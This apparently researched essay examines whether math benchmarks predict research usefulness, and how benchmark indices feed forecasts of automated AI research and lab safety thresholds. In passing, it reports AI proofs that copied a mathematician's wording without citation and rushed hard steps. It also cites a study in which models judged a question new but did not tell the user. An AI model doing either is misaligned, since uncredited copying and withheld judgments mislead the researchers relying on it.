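Dekoninck and colleagues defend their way of making questions by citing a correlation of 0.95 between ArXivMath and FrontierMath Tier 4 scores across 28 models. This correlation is not evidence that the scores reflect usefulness for research.

Scores on different AI benchmarks are often highly correlated. Epoch AI compared pairs of general benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. Even for benchmarks in different categories, such as mathematics and coding, the median was 0.68. One reason is that newer models tend to be better at almost everything. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a single general factor accounts for much of the variation in scores. A second, much smaller factor separates models that are good at working as agents but relatively weak at vision and mathematics from other models.

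Two tests can correlate strongly across very different models and still rank similar models differently. Suppose scores on each test have a standard deviation of 25 points across the 28 models. A correlation of 0.95 leaves 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%, of the variance unexplained. A prediction of a model's FrontierMath score from its ArXivMath score would then typically be wrong by 25 × √0.0975, or about 8 points. An error of that size hardly matters when comparing a model that scores 20% with one that scores 80%, but it could easily change which of two models scoring around 85% looks better.

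If r is the correlation across all the models, and the leading models' ArXivMath scores have a standard deviation u times as large as the full group's, the correlation among the leaders is

r × u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

This assumes the prediction errors are as large for leading models as for the rest. If the leaders' standard deviation is 5 points instead of 25, u is 0.2 and the correlation falls from 0.95 to 0.52. ArXivMath would then explain only about a quarter of the variation in the leaders' FrontierMath scores.

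Even perfect agreement between the two tests wouldn't show that either measures usefulness, since both give the model a finished question and check only its final answer. Competition scores might also have correlated with FrontierMath almost as strongly before they reached their ceiling. Dekoninck and colleagues report that users find MathArena's results consistent with their own experience, which is closer to a measure of usefulness but is anecdotal.

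### First Proof: unpublished problems and human referees

First Proof tests whether AI systems can prove results that mathematicians have proved in their own research but not yet published. In February 2026, anyone could try the first batch of ten problems for a week. According to the Harvard Mathematics Department, the models collectively solved at least six. But the organisers found some of the solutions nearly impossible to check, and they couldn't always tell how much a human had helped. For the second batch, in June, they ran the systems themselves and recruited 30 referees.

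The organisers also made the second batch harder than ordinary research problems. Before the test, contributors gave candidate problems to several leading models for up to 30 minutes each, and none solved any of the ten the organisers chose. Even so, seven of the ten received an acceptable proof from at least one of the four systems tested.

How long a problem took humans was a poor guide to how hard it was for AI. Larry Guth spent about a third of his working time for two weeks on a geometry problem, and no system made substantial progress on it. A problem about random processes took three mathematicians four to five weeks, but one system solved it with a new approach that impressed the referees.

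Abouzaid and Srivastava observe that the systems did best on problems that resembled published results. For example, Richard Schwartz had proved how short a strip of paper can be, relative to its width, and still form a Möbius band, a loop with a half twist. His First Proof problem replaced the paper strip with surfaces that can stretch, so that quoting his theorem would not be enough. Three systems solved it by adapting his earlier proof. Several solutions reused his wording, in places line by line, without citing him, which would count as plagiarism in a human's paper.

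Many solutions also covered the routine steps in great detail but rushed through the hardest ones, which makes a wrong proof slow to detect. A proof that takes days to check may save a mathematician little time. Abouzaid told Harvard FAS that a main finding of the second batch was "how hard it is to check these solutions".

In First Proof's third batch, in October 2026, referees scored each solution for correctness from −1 to 1, and a score of at least 0.5 counted as correct. A system that submitted nothing got zero, so declining was better than submitting a bad proof. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists the models behind each system.

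| System | Models used | Correct proofs out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra and models from Anthropic and Google | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra alone | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

ArXivMath scores would not have reliably predicted these results. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a later model from the same family as Humanize's, answered between 46% and 65% of ArXivMath's questions correctly, yet all of Humanize's proofs contained major errors. MerLean used GPT-6.1 Sol, which leads on ArXivMath, but did worse than GPT-6 Astra alone. Opus 5.5 scored at least 79.8% on every ArXivMath edition from August to October, while Siege got three proofs right. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) notes that Siege declined five problems, so three of the five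 proofs it submitted were correct.

Ten problems are too few to rank systems with similar scores, such as ProofCouncil and GPT-6 Astra. But systems that all used GPT-6 Astra scored from four to nine, which suggests that the harness matters much more for long proofs than for ArXivMath's short answers.

Referees also graded writing and citations, which affect how useful a proof is. First Proof (2026) reports that four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations, compared with seven of ProofCouncil's, and that a third of ProofCouncil's solutions got negative scores for exposition. ProofCouncil cost $1,888 to run and GPT-6 Astra cost $36, so many mathematicians might prefer GPT-6 Astra even though it solved fewer problems.

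ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems than in June. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against combining the two batches into a single success rate, because both the problems and the scoring had changed.

### The Leipzig questions: from 41 unsolved to one

The 100 questions in *Benchmarks in Leipzig* have short answers and draw on published research. Contributors tried to go beyond what a paper would include, for example by asking for a calculation too long for an article. The organisers accepted a question only if at most three of five leading models answered it correctly.

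| Date in 2026 | Attempts at each question | Solved by the best model | Not yet solved by any model |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 13 | 1 by each of 10 models | 44 | 41 |
| May 22 | 20 by each of 3 models | 75 | 16 |
| June 2 | 3 by each of 2 models with longer reasoning | 88 | 2 |
| September 28 | 1 by each of 9 model configurations | 91 | 1 |

The number of unsolved questions fell from 41 to two in less than three weeks, so most of the drop must have come from extra attempts, longer reasoning and access to tools. In the second round, GPT-5.5 solved 75 questions at least once, but only 52% of its 2,000 attempts were correct. The 52% figure is more relevant to a mathematician who asks a question once and can't easily check the answer.

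By September, newer models solved about 90 questions in a single attempt. Unlike the models in the first round, they could search the web and run code. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 90 questions with a code interpreter and 68 without one, but it also used a higher reasoning effort when it had the interpreter. The questions had been public since June, so some of the newer models may have seen them in training.

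The workshop also shows how a benchmark's rules can make it less representative of current research. Many contributors wanted to ask about their ongoing work, but the rules excluded questions that depended on unpublished results. Through the project's chat system, 39 of the 49 contributors had a total of 483 conversations with the models. Those conversations might be better evidence of usefulness than the benchmark, if someone recorded which ones had helped.

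### One model on six tests

GPT-5.5 or its Pro version took most of the tests described so far, which allows a rough comparison.

| Test | Task | Score |
|---|---|---|
| AIME and HMMT 2026 | Competition problems with short answers | 97% |
| USAMO 2026 | Competition proofs | 98% |
| ArXivMath, June 2026 | Short answers from new papers | 83.6% |
| Leipzig, one attempt without tools | Short answers to mathematicians' questions | 44% |
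| First Proof, June 2026 (Pro version) | Proofs of unpublished results | 5 of 10 |
| TCSAlgBench, one run with feedback from a critic | Proofs of theorems from new papers | 15.1% |

The model does very well on competition proofs and fairly well on short answers from new papers, but much worse on proofs of new results. The combination of proof format and research content seems to make the problems hard, since neither explains the low scores on its own.

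Some of the difference is due to selection, since the Leipzig and First Proof sets exclude problems that models solved easily. TCSAlgBench also covers a different field and relies on a model judge, but even GPT-5.5's best five-run result there was far below its ArXivMath score. For a researcher who wants help with proofs, the 97% would be very misleading and the 83.6% somewhat misleading.

### Choosing a topic and recognising a new question

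Researchers also have to decide what to work on. Dekoninck and colleagues tested whether AI agents can do this by asking four of them to write new posts for MathArena's blog. Each agent had to find its own topic and had 48 hours and a $500 budget. Three members of the team reviewed each post.

Sol and Astra, the two OpenAI agents, wrote technically strong posts, but each dealt with a single problem at a length and level unsuitable for a general audience. GLM-5.3 made a moderately interesting observation but wrote it up very badly. Only Opus wrote a highly relevant post with new insights, and that post still needed editing.

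Sol beats Opus on ArXivMath. The reversal here is suggestive, but four posts are too few to establish a ranking, and other reviewers might have had different tastes.

*Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) found that models are better at recognising a new research question than at telling the user it is new. GPT-6 Astra correctly judged 98% of 40 questions from newly accepted papers to be unstudied, but it stated this plainly in only 8% of its ordinary answers. A researcher relying on those answers might abandon a good question because they believe someone has already partly answered it.

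Across 22 models, the more capable ones made more accurate judgements but had a larger gap between what they judged and what they reported, so researchers may not benefit from the improvement. The larger gap doesn't prove that better models report worse, since it could come from judgement improving while reporting stays the same. Zyskind raised Astra's rate of clear reporting from 8% to 95% by asking for the judgement separately and using it to write the answer.

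### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model, with results on 372 open problems in mathematics and computer science. The company withdrew three of them within a day because of errors (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, add that 14 others needed repairs, which they consider normal for advanced mathematics, and that 42% of the results came with complete proofs in Lean.

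OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and reported progress on 372 of them, or roughly 9%. OpenAI counts 63% of those 372 as fully solved, which is about 234 problems, or 6% of all those attempted. Each result took, on average, about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

This is much stronger evidence of research ability than any benchmark score, because the results are new. But it can't show which kind of test better predicts that ability. That would require comparing several models on the same 4,000 problems, and outsiders can't give this model either kind of test because OpenAI hasn't released it.

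In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom explain why such announcements are generally hard to learn from. They draw on a lecture by the mathematician Terence Tao, who pointed out that companies announce their successes but not their failures, and often leave the cost and the amount of human help unclear. OpenAI did disclose roughly how many problems it had tried, but it published the prompts for only ten of the results.

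Adamczewski and Bloom's test gives every model the same 68 open problems from the large collection associated with Paul Erdős, with $300 to prove or disprove each one in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%), and four other systems solved none. Bloom chose the problems for their interest and difficulty, so the 3% isn't comparable with the internal model's 9%. A more useful comparison is with First Proof, where GPT-6 Astra solved seven of ten problems for which humans had already found proofs of at most 12 pages.

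### Are problems from papers representative of research?

Problems from papers resemble research more closely than competition problems do, even after benchmark makers have filtered them. Mathematicians work on a problem because they want to know the answer, whereas competition setters look for problems that a good student can solve in a few hours with standard knowledge. Problems from papers also cover current topics and use specialised definitions.

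How mathematicians use AI gives this argument some support. Among papers from March to August 2026 that disclosed AI assistance, *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) counts 1,225 that used AI to construct proofs, 427 that used it to formalize or verify results, and 146 that used it to formulate problems. Proving stated results is evidently a large part of what researchers want from AI. But these counts measure use, not benefit, and they support the argument more for tests of proofs, such as LemmaBench, than for tests of final answers, such as ArXivMath.

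The main objection is that someone has already posed and solved every problem taken from a paper, so the model is only given problems whose answers can be found. Abouzaid and Srivastava consider finding conjectures and definitions at least as important as proving theorems, but they had no concrete proposal for testing that ability. MathArena doesn't test it either, or how well a model works with a person who asks follow-up questions.

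When a problem has no known solution, a researcher has to judge when to change the approach or give up, because a proof may not exist. For *ProofCouncil* (2026), mathematicians, mostly at ETH Zurich, submitted 30 open problems they wanted an AI to attempt. The paper reports that the system often got stuck, repeatedly trying to repair one flaw in a proof without getting closer to a solution.

Competition problems have the same limitation in a stronger form, because their setters guarantee a short solution. The limitation is therefore no reason to prefer competition scores. It matters less to a mathematician who needs a particular lemma, since they have already posed the problem, and a test built from recent lemmas is a reasonable guide to which model to try. Someone looking for a new research topic would learn very little from any of these scores.

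## What these benchmarks can say about automated AI research

Forecasters want to know when AI systems will do most AI research and how much faster research will then go. Benchmarks built from new papers help answer the first question because they show which well-defined research tasks models can already do. They are much weaker evidence about speed, which also depends on how well researchers choose problems, how long experiments run, the available computing power and how quickly people can check results. A rising score is also ambiguous when the questions change between editions, although a statistical model can correct for much of this.

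Better AI could speed up the research that produces even better AI. If this loop, known as recursive self-improvement, became strong enough, companies and governments would have little time to respond.

### Time horizons, the starting point for many forecasts

Many forecasts start from METR's time horizons instead of benchmarks built from papers. The AI Futures Project, the team behind the scenario *AI 2027*, called METR's test "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. METR's *February 2026 progress report* mentions that one of its researchers published a simplified version of the AI Futures Project's model for estimating when AI will do nearly all AI research.

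METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures a model's time horizon. METR times skilled contractors on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits an S-shaped curve that predicts the model's success rate from the human completion time. The 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate.

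GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but on tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times also come from people new to the task, who usually need longer than someone who knows the project.

From 2019 to 2025, the longest horizon of any model doubled roughly every seven months, slightly more than tripling each year. In January 2026, METR added longer tasks and removed flawed ones. The forecast in *METR Time Horizons* puts the newer rate at about tenfold per year, or one doubling every three to four months. A forecaster can extend such a trend to tasks that take people months, then estimate how much of AI research consists of tasks of that length or shorter.

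A trend in time horizons can depend on which tasks are in the test. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) acknowledges that its trend is somewhat sensitive to this. It also reports that METR measured human completion times for only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and had to estimate the rest.

In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. The leading model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. Its successor, Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after it, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, so by March Cotra thought her forecast was much too low (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). However, the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the estimate is consistent with almost no improvement or with a huge one. In May, METR warned that its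 tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

### When the questions change, so does the score

A refreshed benchmark has a similar problem every time a new edition appears. If the best score rises from 60% to 80%, the models may have improved or the new questions may be easier. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, separates these explanations by estimating the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together. It predicts a score with the formula

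p = σ(α(θ − d)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

- p is the expected score, or the chance of a correct answer if there is no partial credit.
- θ is the model's ability.
- d is the question's difficulty. When θ equals d, the expected score is 50%.
- α is the question's discrimination, which determines how steeply the expected score rises with ability.
- σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

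Suppose a model has an ability of 2 and every question has a discrimination of 1. If the questions in one edition have a difficulty of 0.6, the model's expected score is σ(1.4), or 80%. If the questions in the next edition have a difficulty of 1.6, its expected score is σ(0.4), or 60%. The same model's expected score falls by 20 points because the questions are harder.

Harder questions can also hide progress. A new model with an ability of 3 would again have an expected score of 80% on the harder edition. Someone who saw only the best score from each edition would conclude that nothing had improved.

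For example, five models took both the August and October 2026 editions of ArXivMath, and four of them scored lower in October. If α is 1, their scores imply that the October questions were harder by about 0.5 on average, enough to lower a score of 80% to about 71%. This estimate is rough, because the estimates from individual models range from no change to an increase of about 1.1, and each edition has only about 50 questions.

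### Linking one edition to the next

The formula depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty, so adding 1 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions the same. Two editions therefore share a common scale only if at least one model has been tested on both.

In the example above, the model with an ability of 2 scored 80% on the first edition and 60% on the second, which shows that the second edition is harder by 1. A newer model that scores 80% on the second edition must have an ability of about 3. Without testing it on the first edition, we would expect it to score about 92% there.

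An older model is usually best for comparing the difficulty of two editions, because both can be newer than its training data. A newer model may have trained on the answers to the old edition, which would inflate its score on that edition. This would make the new edition look harder than it is compared with the old one, and so exaggerate the progress between them. The comparison therefore requires developers to keep old models available and benchmark makers to keep paying to run them.

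Dekoninck and colleagues use this method to combine MathArena's results. They estimate each model's ability and each question's difficulty and discrimination from all available scores, including those from retired competitions. They keep a model's real score on every question it has attempted and use the formula to estimate its scores on the others. The model's expected performance is its average score over the active questions.

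To test the predictions, they withheld one model's score on one benchmark, fitted the formula to all the other scores, and compared the prediction with the real score. The average error over 258 such tests was 5.5 percentage points. Giving every question the same discrimination produced almost the same ranking of models. Removing one family of benchmarks at a time changed the ranking more. Three of the top ten models fell out of the top ten in at least one of these trials, and one of the other seven moved by six places.

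By this measure, the best model's expected performance rose from 17.6% for o4-mini, the leader in May 2025, to 80.6% for GPT-6.1 Sol in October 2026. GPT-5, the best model in late summer 2025, was still a little under 20%, so nearly all of the rise happened in about a year. The 63-point rise is more than ten times the average prediction error, so there is little doubt that models have improved greatly on these tasks.

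The size of the rise is less certain. The estimate for o4-mini connects its results on older tests with questions written more than a year later, so its error could be larger than average. MathArena also gave models coding tools in August 2026, and the formula has no separate term for tools, so some of the estimated ability may come from the harness. Another part comes from honesty, since a model can raise its BrokenArXiv score by admitting that it has no proof.

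### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the same formula for a much wider range of subjects. It gives each benchmark as a whole its own difficulty and slope, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, whereas MathArena treats each question separately. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, which fixes the scale for every other model. The index includes a model only if the model has at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90%, because ability is hard to estimate from scores near 0% or 100%.

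Two benchmarks with the same difficulty can differ in how well they separate models. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4. As a model's index rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI separates models better in this range but stops being useful at a lower index than WeirdML does. The formula predicts nearly equal ARC-AGI scores, 98.0% and 98.7%, for models at 164 and 166.

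GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 were two leading models before Anthropic and OpenAI released newer ones in November 2026. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports an overall index of 166 for Astra and 164 for Fable 5.1. Astra reached a record 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, below Fable 5.1's 167. AI research requires a lot of software engineering, so a model that leads on problems from mathematics papers may not be the one that speeds up AI research most. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* accounts for such differences by estimating four abilities for each model instead of one.

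Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, raises a more basic objection, arguing that AI capability has no scale on which each extra unit is the same amount of improvement, as each extra degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature. A benchmark can usually show which of two models is better, but not how much better. Item response theory doesn't remove this objection, because its units come from the choice of formula and benchmarks. The objection especially matters for claims that progress has doubled in speed, which require equal units over time.

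### How an index enters a laboratory's safety threshold

AI companies publish safety frameworks with thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and some thresholds concern AI research. One in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy refers to a "dramatic acceleration" of progress. A company can't measure such an acceleration with a single benchmark, so it has to combine test scores with other evidence.

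According to *Epoch AI*, a page of notes on that organisation, Anthropic adapted the ECI for its own use. Its version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Its scores aren't comparable with the public ones, and few results link the internal and public data.

This index is central to the public part of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the assessment's main finding that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's contribution to research, with some uncertainty. Cotra, who works at METR, read the assessment alongside Anthropic's policy and thought the company had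 already crossed the threshold.

The estimate also depends on which models it includes. Mowshowitz reports that adding unreleased models raised an estimate based on the index from about 1.7 to about 1.9. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had published six weeks earlier, gave a speed-up of at least 1.5. Someone looking only at public models could have seen a single jump in ability instead of a lasting change of pace.

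The figure of two is uncertain, with a range that runs from a modest change to a very large one. The index could also rise faster because developers have concentrated on the skills its benchmarks measure. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that the measures showing acceleration were mostly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and developers can easily train models by trial and error. Progress may not have accelerated as much in other areas.

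Outsiders can't examine most of the other evidence. METR says Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

### From task scores to research speed

Even a perfect measure of how well models do research tasks wouldn't show how fast research will go. Suppose that AI makes a share s of researchers' work k times faster and leaves the rest unchanged. The overall speed-up is

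1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

If coding takes half of a team's time and AI makes that coding ten times faster, the team works about 1.8 times as fast. Even if coding became instantaneous, the team would work only twice as fast. To make research ten times faster, AI would have to speed up at least 90% of the work.

The formula is too pessimistic in one respect, because it assumes people keep working in the same way. When code becomes quick to write, researchers can run many small tests before committing to an expensive experiment, and AI may also learn to do the remaining tasks. But the formula shows why a high benchmark score can go with a modest speed-up, because the tasks that benchmarks leave out may come to take up most of the time.

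Choosing a problem is one such task, since a human researcher has already judged every problem from a paper worth studying. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents METR's latest tests of skills relevant to AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that one task was to design a new AI evaluation, which is itself AI research. METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful, though the best recent models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, had improved from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar".

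Experiments also take time and computing power, however quickly a model writes the code. Some training runs need thousands of chips for several weeks, and a company with a fixed number of chips can't test every idea its models produce. Benchmarks made from machine-learning papers, such as ResearchGym, mostly avoid such large experiments to keep costs down. A model that does well on these benchmarks may still be poor at deciding which large experiments are worth running.

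Someone must then review the results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude writes much of the company's code while engineers direct and review it, and that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality. METR's estimate of a doubling in the pace of progress covers a different period and outcome, but it also suggests that a large increase in code produces a considerably smaller gain in research.

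Reviewing research may be harder than reviewing software. Ding and colleagues classified nine automated research systems as running the whole cycle from idea to revised idea without a person. Seven of them only reran experiments mechanically, and another had no outside check on its claims. The ninth had its results tested externally during the cycle, but it predates language-model agents. If people have to check every claim, they can become the slowest part of the process.

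### Comparing the evidence

Forecasters can combine several kinds of evidence, each with a different weakness.

| Evidence | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks from new papers | Success on problems that someone has already posed and solved | Leaves out choosing problems and most large experiments |
| Time horizons | Length of task that a model can complete | Has few very long tasks, and many of their human times are estimates |
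| Surveys of researchers | How much researchers think AI helps them | People judge their own speed-up poorly |
| Company records | Code, experiments and model progress inside a laboratory | Outsiders can rarely check them |

Tasks from new papers can be inspected and are hard to memorise, but results on them are better at ruling out rapid automation than at establishing it. If models stopped improving on short, clearly stated research problems, they would be unlikely to take over whole projects soon. The large improvement on MathArena removes that reason for doubt, but it does not show whether models can do the rest of a research project.

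The machine-learning benchmarks are closer to AI research than the mathematics ones, but they are too small and change too rarely to give a reliable trend. Their makers also couldn't easily measure difficulty by how long the work takes people, as METR does, because papers seldom record that time. Even when the time is known, it may be a poor guide to how hard the work is for AI, as First Proof found with its mathematics problems.

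Surveys address AI's effect on research more directly, because researchers can consider all of their work. But in its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) concluded that a survey of how staff used the company's models provided little evidence about the level of risk. It criticised the survey's sample size and the wording and coarseness of its questions, and noted that earlier studies had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys. METR also thought the report had overlooked that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

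Company records may be the best evidence because they cover real projects from start to finish, but they are also the hardest to verify. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report it reviews relied substantially on private evidence, including internal research tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration. Companies have a commercial reason to withhold such records and may have an interest in how people interpret them.

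Realistic work samples could fill part of the gap. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the ECI, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. A model can therefore lead the index and still fall short of an ordinary research job, though that doesn't make the index wrong.

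### Rapid automation or bottlenecks

Forecasters who expect rapid automation can answer the argument about bottlenecks with METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic's models are improving, which already includes the time people spent waiting for experiments and checking results. If the pace has doubled anyway, those delays haven't prevented an acceleration so far. Mowshowitz adds that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further, although Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that conclusion.

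Some forecasters extrapolate from Anthropic's internal records. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, uses them to estimate that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and could do nearly all of it by the end of that year. Cautious forecasts have also been too low recently. Ryan Greenblatt, for example, expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, which is at or below the bottom of METR's range.

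This kind of extrapolation assumes that companies will automate the remaining tasks as quickly as the earlier ones. They may not, because they probably automated the easiest and most checkable work first. *METR Time Horizons* gives another reason to expect a slowdown, arguing that recent gains came from rapidly increasing the computing power spent on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from trial and error. Once this training takes up a large share of total computing power, companies can't keep increasing it as quickly.

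The most direct evidence for the sceptics comes from Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), which compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with figures from OpenAI and Google on the tasks AI completes inside those companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI has also said that its models do worse on real tasks from employees than on METR's original tasks, according to Newsroom America.

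Part of this gap may come from measuring human time differently, since METR's contractors start without the background knowledge that employees have. But even if the whole 33-fold gap is real, it needn't delay automation for long, because it amounts to about five doublings. If the internal horizon doubled every four months, it would reach today's extrapolated figure in about 20 months. If it doubled every seven months, it would take about three years.

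The internal horizon's growth rate therefore matters more than its present length. Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the benchmark extrapolations predicted, so the gap was widening. If that continues, forecasts based on benchmark trends will be wrong by many years, but four months of data from one company can't establish a trend.
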